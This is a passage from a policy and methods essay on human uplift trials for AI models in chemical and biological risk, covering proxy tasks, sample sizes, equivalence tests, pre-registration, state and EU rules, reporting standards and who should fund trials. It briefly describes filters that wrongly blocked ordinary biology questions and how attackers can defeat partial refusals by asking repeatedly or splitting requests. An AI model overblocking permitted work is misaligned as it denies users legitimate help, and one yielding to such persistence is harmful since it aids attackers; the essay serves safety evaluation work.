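But a task can also be too hard, as the core tasks in Active Site's trial were. If almost nobody succeeds with or without the model, the study will miss any help that doesn't lead to complete success.

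Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making an easy task harder by limiting the time or giving people incomplete materials or mislabelled samples. Limited time may be realistic, but a deliberately wrong label could turn the study into a test of whether the model can spot the mislabelling. The result would then be a poor guide to how much the model helps people with other obstacles.

A study is more useful if it divides the task into stages and gives people who fail at one stage a finished sample so they can continue with the next. Researchers can then see where the model helps. But multiplying the success rates of the stages doesn't always give the success rate for the whole task. If half the participants can do both stages of a two-stage task and the other half can do neither, each stage has a success rate of 50%. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true rate for the whole task is 50%. At least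 some participants should therefore attempt the whole task without finished samples.

#### Can a similarity score validate the proxy?

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more formal way to choose proxy tasks. Experts score each task on 18 features, such as complexity, the biology it requires, the tools needed and how easily others could detect it. A formula then turns the scores for the proxy, p, and the dangerous task, t, into a single measure of similarity:

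S = Σ(wᵢpᵢtᵢ) / [Σ(wᵢpᵢ) × Σ(wᵢtᵢ)]

Here S stands for similarity, not the ratio for people and models working together. Each w is a weight that reflects how much a feature matters.

The formula doesn't work as printed. Doubling every weight leaves their relative importance unchanged, but it doubles the top of the fraction and quadruples the bottom, so S falls by half. The paper's example compares a protocol for making a harmless protein with a plan for acquiring biological materials that could be misused. With every weight set to 1, the scores give

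S = 5.42 / (9.0 × 10.0) ≈ 0.06

With every weight set to 1/18, they give about 1.08. The paper reports 0.78 but doesn't list the weights behind it.

A standard measure called cosine similarity would fix the scaling problem:

S = Σ(wᵢpᵢtᵢ) / √[Σ(wᵢpᵢ²) × Σ(wᵢtᵢ²)]

With equal weights of any size, the example then scores 0.90. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two lists of 18 random numbers between 0 and 1 would typically score about 0.75. The tasks score 0.99 on the 14 features that describe skills and resources, but only 0.65 on the four that describe risk. Some of that gap is desirable, because a harmless proxy should be able to do less damage than a dangerous task.

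Vaccaro and colleagues next convert similarity (S) into a probability that the proxy is valid. Their formula gives 88% for S = 0.78, but it also gives 68% for S = 0, so even a proxy with nothing in common with the dangerous task would count as probably valid. They present these numbers only as an example, and real data could produce a very different curve.

The paper also gives two different standards for a valid proxy. The main text requires an R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy predicts more than a quarter of the variation in results on other tasks. The appendix requires a correlation of only 0.25, which is an R² of about 0.06, so a proxy that only just met this standard would leave about 94% of the variation unexplained.

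Testing the method would take a lot of work even with a better formula. To have a 95% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.25 from zero, researchers would need to run uplift studies of both tasks in about 200 pairs. They can't do this for pairs in which the dangerous task is too dangerous to attempt. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing the method first on pairs of similar tasks that are safe to study, but researchers would still have to assume that the relationship holds for dangerous ones.

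For now, it makes more sense to ask specialists which skills the two tasks share and which they don't, and to record their answers before anyone sees the results. The list of features could help organise that discussion but wouldn't settle it.

### How many people the study needs

The number of participants a study needs depends on the baseline, the smallest increase the researchers want to detect and how often they are willing to be wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% statistical power at the 5% significance level. A study that meets this standard has at most a 5% chance of missing an increase of the chosen size.

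For a success rate of p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, a common approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level and 1.645 from the 95% power. For a rise from 5% to 25%, the calculation is

n = 13.0 × (0.0475 + 0.1875) / 0.20² ≈ 77

The table also shows the numbers for a stricter significance level of 0.5%.

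| Without the model | With the model | U | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5 | 77 | 117 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 715 | 1,091 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 467 | 712 |

Detecting a fivefold increase from 1% to 5% takes about six times as many people as detecting one from 5% to 25%, because the gap between the groups is four percentage points instead of 20. Researchers therefore can't work out how large their study should be if they know only the ratio they want to detect.

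Many studies are too small to detect the effect in the second row. By the same approximation, a study that split 110 participants, the median in the RAND interviews, into two equal groups would have only about a 17% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%.

The figure of 77 is slightly too low, because fewer than four people in the control group would probably succeed, and the approximation is unreliable with such small counts. A standard correction raises the number to 87. If 15% of participants drop out, the researchers need to recruit about 103 for each group, or just over 300 for a trial with a control group and separate groups for safeguards on and off.

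If people in the control group secretly use AI, the study needs even more participants. In the earlier example, where 30% of the control group cheated, it would need 190 people per group instead of 77.

A study that compares scores can need fewer people than one that compares success rates. If a model raises the average score by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, about 26 people per group are enough. This is one reason companies can run planning studies more cheaply than laboratory trials. But a higher score for a plan may not mean more people would succeed at carrying it out.

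Testing whether a model helps one kind of user more than another takes more participants than measuring its average effect. If the difference in benefit between novices and experts is as large as the average effect, detecting it takes about four times as many people. A trial with 20 novices and 20 experts can report results for each group, but it gives only a rough estimate of the difference between them.

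#### How strict the significance test should be

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, ten times stricter than the 5% level, because false discoveries would set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a real danger.

The stricter significance level makes a study more likely to miss a real effect unless it includes more people. With 77 people per group, a study would have about a 21% chance of missing a rise from 5% to 25%, up from about 5%.

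The two recommendations are easier to reconcile if not everything depends on statistical significance. *Principles and Guidelines* treats the strength of evidence as a matter of degree, so researchers could call a large increase with p = 0.02 suggestive, and the company could still strengthen its safeguards. It would be reasonable to require stronger evidence before announcing a scientific discovery than before taking a precaution.

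### What it takes to show that uplift is small

A study that finds no significant difference has not shown that a model is safe. If five out of 100 people succeed without the model and 11 out of 100 succeed with it, the difference is not significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.12). But the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from a decrease of about 1.5 percentage points to an increase of about 13.5.

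For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing. In an ordinary test, researchers assume that the model makes no difference and look for evidence that it does. In an equivalence test, they assume that the difference is too large to ignore and have to show that it isn't.

Before the study, researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one against an increase as large as the margin and one against a decrease of the same size. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the difference is probably within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls within the margin.

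In the example, that interval runs from about −0.3 to 12.3 points. With a margin of five points, the study shows neither that there is any uplift nor that the uplift is acceptably small. With a margin of 20 points, it would show that the uplift is acceptably small. Companies therefore have to choose the margin before they see the results and explain why a smaller increase would be tolerable.

A fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a safety concern, would be a generous margin. With a baseline success rate of 5%, researchers using that margin could dismiss a rise to 15% as too small to matter.

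For safety, only the upper limit matters, because nobody needs protection from a model that makes attackers less successful. If the true success rate is 5% in both groups, the number of people each group needs for a 95% chance of passing this one-sided test is

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / margin²

A trial needs about 412 people per group to rule out a five-percentage-point increase in the success rate, and more than 10,000 per group to rule out a one-point increase. No realistic laboratory trial could be that large, although one extra success in every 100 attempts would be alarming if each success could start an epidemic. For harms on that scale, a company can use a trial to rule out large uplift, but it also needs other evidence that attackers would be stopped at a later step or that few people would try.

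### Decisions to make before the results arrive

The researchers should write down their outcome, margin, sample size and method of analysis before they collect any data. Otherwise, they could measure many outcomes and emphasise whichever result suited them. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing a single main outcome, or a combination of outcomes with fixed weights, and treating the rest as secondary.

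The plan should also state how the researchers expect the model to help and how that could fail. For example, if they expect it to correct mistakes, they should record how many mistakes participants make and how many the model catches. They could then tell whether a disappointing result came from the model giving bad advice or from people ignoring good advice. Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that detailed description should replace formal tests in this field, because people and circumstances vary so much. But that variation is also a reason to randomise a large number of people, and a study can combine detailed description with a formal test.

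Researchers usually publish such plans in an open registry, but a plan for a weapons study could help an attacker. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep a secure registry and have independent specialists review each plan before the study starts. This seems better than leaving the only copy with the company whose model is being tested.

A sound study also needs rules for grading. In Gupta and colleagues' study, staff removed remarks from the plans that would have revealed to graders who had used the model. Another expert joined the grading when scores differed by at least three points on the 11-point scales or when probability estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends practice sessions for graders and a minimum level of agreement between them.

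#### Three proposed standards

The three most detailed proposals differ in what they would count as a finding.

| Choice | Vaccaro and colleagues | *Principles and Guidelines* | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | People alone, model alone, both together | People with and without AI | New plans with and without AI; plans revised with AI |
| Significance level | 5% | 0.5% for new claims | 5% after a strict correction |
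| Size of effect that matters | U ≥ 5, as an example | Researchers set it in advance | At least 10% of the measure's scale |
| Several outcomes | Report corrected and uncorrected results | Choose one main outcome | Any measure can count if it improves in both comparisons |

*Principles and Guidelines* offers the most complete checklist of the three, but it acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves studies. Its requirements are also heavy for a small team. Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal is the best suited to detecting danger, apart from its method for validating proxy tasks. Only Gupta and colleagues' proposal comes with a large study of harmful uplift that followed the proposal's rules.

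Gupta and colleagues call their method a threshold exceedance framework. Researchers decide beforehand who counts as a non-expert, which weapons and stages of an attack the study covers, and what results would count as uplift. The structure is sound, and another company could use it with different limits.

The final decision rule is weaker. Material uplift, the improvement in both new and revised plans, is not enough by itself. The model must also meet three further criteria:

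- experts rate its instruction as expert-level or better in at least 10% of plans;
- it gives interactive technical instruction in more than 70% of plans;
- experts' average estimates of the plans' chances of success exceed a rate based on past attacks.

The test for technical instruction is too easy to be useful. It requires one word from a list that includes "steps" and "procedure" and one from a list that includes "gram" and "liter". A conversation about a cake recipe could pass. At least 96% of cases passed in every domain, so the test did little to distinguish them.

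The comparison with past attacks has no control group, so it can't show whether the model improved anyone's chances. Its threshold is also lowest where past attackers failed most often. The estimated chance of delivering a weapon had to be at least 55% for chemical plans, 26% for biological plans and 7% for radiological plans. The radiological threshold is based on only three successes in 42 plots, but the study's estimate of 23% would exceed any threshold within the 95% confidence interval for that rate, roughly 2% to 19%.

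Because a model must meet all the criteria to get the label, the three additional ones can only prevent it from being applied. A model could double novices' chances of success and still not get the label if those chances remained below the historical rate. It is also somewhat unclear how the rule was applied to the radiological domain, which the study's summary table marks as showing material uplift, although the text describes a significant improvement only in new plans. A company that adopts the framework would do better to act on material uplift alone and use the other measures to decide what to investigate next.

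## How should results be reported, checked and tied to decisions?

The European Union and three American states have rules on how developers of the most advanced models should assess catastrophic risks. None of these rules appears to require a company to run an uplift study. They mostly leave the choice of tests to the company and regulate what it must disclose about them.

### What the rules require

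The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Its part on catastrophic risks, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists human uplift studies among its example evaluation methods, along with question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and several others. A company that signs the code can choose other methods from the list instead.

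A regulator could still argue that the code sometimes implicitly requires an uplift study. Signatories promise "state-of-the-art" evaluations that suit the risk, and the code defines the risk from chemical and biological weapons partly as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. That is close to a definition of uplift, which a question set can't measure directly. A company could reply that the code's rules on validity concern how well a test predicts the model's behaviour, not what people achieve with the model. Both readings seem defensible, so a company that prefers question sets has little reason to change.

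California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a model, it must also summarise the risk assessments it made under that framework, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The section doesn't specify a test method, so a company whose framework includes only question sets has no uplift results to report. A company that commits to human trials in its framework must either run them or change the framework and publish the change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law therefore makes such commitments more binding, which may also discourage companies from making them.

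New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules. The department might be able to use this power to demand more detail about human trials. The bill published by the New York State Senate also makes outside trials easier, because lending a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it.

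*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance. LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*, lists other duties, including publishing a framework and summaries of risk assessments, but mentions no particular kind of test. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but a company that never promised to run a human trial could pass the audit without one.

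| Rules | When they apply | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary where necessary |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Public summaries of assessments made under its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Summaries of assessments, and later the results of audits |

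Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. If so, that standard includes no duty to measure uplift. The omission is odd given the harm these laws aim to prevent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury on a large scale. It is hard to judge how much a model would contribute without estimating what people could do if they didn't have it.

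The EU code has the strictest reporting rules of the four. A company's report to the AI Office must include all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risk, a comparison with human baselines where applicable, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public may see only a summary, so the AI Office could know how many people took part in a trial and how they scored while everyone else knew only the company's conclusion.

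The code also suggests that evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days to design, run and analyse their tests. An eight-week laboratory trial takes about 40 business days before analysis, so a company could always follow this suggestion and still leave too little time for such a trial.

### STREAM, a standard for reports

If companies had to run uplift studies, they would also need to know what to report. One detailed proposal, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), sets out 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests. The criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline and the interpretation. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed the proposal with feedback from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

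A reader can score a company's report by giving it one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can properly scrutinise a test only if the report fully meets all 28 criteria. The score measures how much the company disclosed, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the company describes it well enough for readers to see the flaws.

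The 28 criteria are for tests of a model on its own. An appendix gives provisional advice for uplift studies, based on interviews with people who work on them. The table shows the main points.

| Part of the study | What the report should explain |
|---|---|
| Task | Why the researchers chose it, how they measured results and whether they consulted specialists |
| Participants | What counted as a novice, how recruitment worked, what experience people had and how large an effect the study could detect |
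| Groups | What the researchers did to stop cheating and sharing between groups, and any notable cases of either |
| AI system | Which models and tools people used, whether safeguards were on, and how much training and experience people had with AI |

Many of the criteria for ordinary tests, including those on scores and uncertainty, also apply to human trials. Anthropic's account of its chemistry trial of Mythos 5 would fail the criterion on scores because it gave no scores. McCaslin and colleagues also give no credit for information that appears only in another document. This rule would have helped readers of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 trial, who had to look for the group sizes in a later model's system card.

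Two of the criteria on interpretation would be especially informative for uplift studies. Under them, companies should report how long their staff had to consider the results before release and any notable disagreements about what the results meant. An average rating would hide a disagreement as wide as the one among the chemistry experts who assessed Mythos 5.1.

#### What a company may leave out

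Under STREAM, companies may withhold details that could help an attacker, such as how to obtain a weapon, how to complete a critical step or little-known facts about a pathogen. They may also withhold proprietary methods. If they withhold either, they must give the missing details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in their report.

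Companies can black out part of an example instead of removing the whole example. In one sample text, McCaslin and colleagues black out the name of a pathogen and the steps of a protocol but give the approximate length of the hidden passages and the difficulty of the question. A company could do the same with the plans participants write in an uplift study.

### Results with and without safeguards

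Readers can't tell from a single uplift figure whether a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities or because its safeguards work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report test results both with and without safeguards. In their example, which uses models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic requests from an attacker, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

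Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking questions as a substitute. A low rate of compliance may also be less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can ask again. If a model complies with 15% of requests and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%

Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice a user who keeps trying. But a human trial accounts for this persistence much better than a count of refusals does, because participants can rephrase a request or split it into smaller ones.

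To decide how to release a model, a company needs to know the uplift both with and without safeguards. If uplift is large without safeguards but small with them, the company can reasonably sell access while keeping the weights secure. If uplift is small in both cases, the model may be safe for now, but the company learns almost nothing from the trial about the safeguards, because there was little dangerous help for them to block.

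The result with safeguards can also go out of date if the safeguards change, even when the model stays the same. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and in August 2026 it cut these false alarms by about 85%, according to Hindustan Times. A looser filter may let through more requests of both kinds, dangerous and harmless. A trial with the original filters would not have measured the help available after the update, but the result of a trial without safeguards would still apply.

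The EU code already requires companies to make this kind of comparison, between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from a "fully elicited" model. But they can make it without human participants.

### Checking a study that stays secret

Outsiders need a way to know that a company did not change its plan after seeing the results, even when the plan is too dangerous to publish. The secure government registry that Vaccaro and colleagues propose would help. It would be more useful if it also published a short entry as each study began, listing the model, the type of task and the planned number of participants. Outsiders would then know that a trial existed even if the company kept its details secret.

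A company could also publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one word does. A reviewer who is later shown the plan can recalculate the code and confirm that the text is the original. Publishing the code takes little effort and reveals nothing dangerous. But a company could prepare ten plans, publish ten codes and later show the reviewer whichever plan suited the result, so an independent body still has to hold every plan.

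The reviewer also needs the full report, the data for each participant, the grading rubric and a sample of conversations with the model. The reviewer should state publicly whether the researchers followed the plan, whether the missing details really are dangerous, and whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. Confirming receipt of the documents is not enough. A reviewer who disagrees with the company should be able to publish the disagreement.

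Existing rules contain parts of this system. California's law requires companies to describe and justify what they remove from a published document, and to keep the complete version for five years. When independent evaluators get access to a model after its release, the EU code allows the company to delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The code also defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A consultancy that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet that definition.

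### When to run another trial

No company can run a human trial for every update, so a standard has to define which changes call for one. The obvious trigger is a large rise in scores on capability tests, which should be measured from the last model tested in a human trial rather than the last model released. Suppose a rise of ten points calls for a trial, and each new model scores four points higher than the one before. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would never trigger another trial, even though the third new model would score twelve points higher than the last one tested in a trial.

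The EU code similarly lets a company skip some assessments for a model that is no more capable than a "safe reference model". The reference model must normally have been through a full risk assessment. But any model that was on the market before the code was published can also qualify, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A standard for uplift should not include that exception, because many of those models were never tested in a human trial.

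Test scores can't be the only trigger for a new trial, because a model that already scores 95% can't improve by ten points, however much more useful it becomes. A new trial may also make sense when a model gains an ability that changes how people work with it, such as watching live video of a laboratory bench. The same applies when there is evidence that newer models might help people more than an earlier trial found, such as SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of Active Site's trial.

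Under the code, a company must update its report to the AI Office for reasons like these, and usually every six months for its most capable models. A limit of one year would be more realistic for human trials. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that developers may run uplift studies outside their normal schedule to check their assumptions about what holds attackers back. This is a good use of human trials, since they can show whether the company's cheaper tests still measure the right thing.

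A new way of bypassing safeguards changes how many people can reach the unrestricted model but not what they can do with it. The company therefore needs to measure the safeguards again but can keep its earlier uplift result.

### Could a fivefold increase be the limit?

A standard also has to define how much uplift should change a company's decision. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of U ≥ 5, which is simple and would allow comparison between companies, but it has serious problems as a fixed limit for every model.

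The acceptable increase depends on the harm. Suppose that N people a year attempt a crime, a share b of them get past the safeguards, and society is willing to accept at most T additional successes a year. If the number of attempts stays the same, the largest acceptable increase in the success rate is

D = T / (N × b)

With 20 attempts a year and 10% of attackers getting past the safeguards, the denominator is 2. If the crime could kill thousands of people, society might accept one additional success in 50 years, so T = 0.02 and D is one percentage point. If the crime is much less serious and society accepts one additional success every two years, T = 0.5 and D is 25 points. With a baseline of 5%, the first limit corresponds to U = 1.2 and the second to U = 6. On these invented figures, the same fivefold rule would be far too lax for the first crime and slightly too strict for the second.

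If a model's true uplift is exactly fivefold, chance will put a trial's estimate below five about half the time. A company that acts only on estimates of five or more would therefore fail to act in about half of such trials.

The rule should also use the uncertainty around the estimate. It is better to treat a model as safe only if the whole confidence interval lies below the limit than to treat it as dangerous only if the whole interval lies above it. The first approach gives a company that wants to relax its safeguards a reason to pay for a larger study. The second would reward companies for running small studies, because their intervals are so wide that almost no result could trigger action.

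Credible evidence of a fivefold rise in novices' success at a dangerous task should lead to stronger safeguards, almost regardless of the details. A smaller increase should not count as proof that the model is safe.

### Writing the decision down first

The company should record what it will do after each possible result, including an inconclusive one. The table shows a simple version, where the limit is the largest increase in the success rate the company considers acceptable.

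| Result of the trial | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is below the limit | It may relax safeguards that exist only because of this risk |
| The interval includes the limit | It keeps its precautionary safeguards and decides whether a larger study is worthwhile |
| The whole interval is above the limit | It strengthens the safeguards and tests them before release, and does not publish the weights |

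The limit has to be set first, because it can determine which row a result belongs in. Active Site's interval for a typical task, 0.74 to 2.62, belongs in the first row if the limit is fivefold and in the second if it is twofold.

McCaslin and colleagues also want companies to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. In their sample text, an imaginary company tells the British and American AI institutes, before testing, that it will move its model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is an increase of at least 30 percentage points in novices' success. The others concern benchmark scores, red-teaming, threat scenarios and the opinion of an expert panel.

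The text is a good example of disclosure, but the rule would be a poor one to copy. Under it, a model could raise novices' success by 60 points and still stay at the lower level if only one other condition held. Direct evidence of large uplift should be enough on its own to move a model to the higher level, and a company should combine weaker kinds of evidence only when it has no such evidence.

The EU code ties results to release decisions more clearly than the state laws described above. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. Otherwise they must restrict, delay, withdraw or recall it as necessary. But each company defines the acceptable level of risk itself, so how strict the promise is depends on the company.

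### Models that arrive during the study

A company may release a better model before a trial of its old one ends. If the trial finds large uplift from the old model, the company should strengthen the new model's safeguards. If the trial finds little uplift, the company should keep the precautions it would use without the trial until it has more evidence.

The researchers can sometimes add the new model to the study. Medical researchers do something similar in platform trials, which compare several treatments with one control group and add new treatments along the way. Sharing a control group saves the expense of recruiting one for each model. But the researchers should compare the new model's users only with control participants who start at about the same time, since the tasks, the staff or the internet may have changed. If they add a model halfway through a trial with 100 control participants,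 only about 50 can serve as its baseline.

When that isn't possible, the researchers can ask the new model the questions that participants asked the old one and check whether its advice is better at the points where people failed. This can show whether the old result is still plausible, but it can't produce a new estimate of uplift, because people would ask different questions after getting better answers.

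The plan could also include an expiry date. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies predict how their models' performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if the weights will be public. If a company expects a large improvement before a trial ends, it should decide in advance how it will test the later model.

### Who should run the trials, and who should pay?

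An uplift trial needs money, people with rare skills, early access to models, and enough independence for others to believe the result. No single kind of organisation has all four.

| Who runs the trial | Independence | Speed | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company | Weak, because the company benefits from a reassuring result | Fastest, since work can start before the model is finished | Protects dangerous details, but can also hide unwelcome results |
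| A shared industry programme | Better, though all the members may prefer a reassuring result | Slower, because members have to agree on tasks and dates | Competitors must trust the same team with unreleased models |
| A public institute | Potentially strongest, depending on who funds it | Depends on staff and early access | Can protect dangerous details, but may publish little |

Companies are best placed to run short planning studies because they can remove the model's safeguards and keep its version fixed during the study. The Frontier Model Forum recommends an appropriate separation between the teams that assess models and those that develop them, to make such studies more objective. This helps, but both teams still have the same employer, so a company's own study needs an outside reviewer before it can support a decision to relax safeguards.

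A shared programme makes more sense for laboratory trials. The EU code recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and several companies could use the same control group. If four companies each ran a trial with 100 people using its model and 100 controls, they would need 800 participants. If they shared a control group of 200, they would need 600 and have a more precise baseline. Each participant given a model would have to use only that one, unlike participants in Active Site's trial.

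Public institutes, unlike companies, can test the models of developers that don't cooperate. Anyone can download a model with public weights and run a trial without the developer's permission. For developers that publish weights but no biological test results, this may be the only realistic way to get an estimate. The result would come after the release, so it could inform governments and other defenders but not prevent the model from spreading.

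#### The British laboratory

In autumn 2026, the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research with AI and to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times describes it as the first of its kind in the world. The Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will work with it on research and aims to provide access to its models.

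Neither aim commits the Lab to running uplift trials, but the Lab seems well suited to them. It should have specialists, government backing and close relations with three leading developers. One large laboratory trial a year for five years would use half of the government's contribution, even if each cost £10 million.

The Lab's funding is a reason for caution. If the companies' commitments reach £200 million, they will make up two-thirds of the total, and two of the developers whose models most need testing will be the Lab's largest backers. This doesn't mean the Lab would hide a bad result, but the Lab would be easier to trust if the government paid for uplift trials from its own share, or if the companies could not reduce their contributions after a result they disliked.

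Independence is also difficult because so few people do this work. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, lead author of the study that found large uplift on biology questions and computing tasks, was at Scale AI when it appeared and has worked at OpenAI since June 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Such moves bring expertise into companies that need it but leave fewer experienced people to check those companies' work.

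The work is probably best divided between companies and a public institute. Companies would run planning studies of their most important models and send the full reports to the institute. About once a year, the institute would commission a laboratory trial that compared several companies' models with a shared control group, and would publish the group sizes and results for each model. Companies could fund the trial through a fixed fee that did not depend on the findings. If only volunteers paid, other companies would benefit without contributing, so the fee would eventually need to be required by law.
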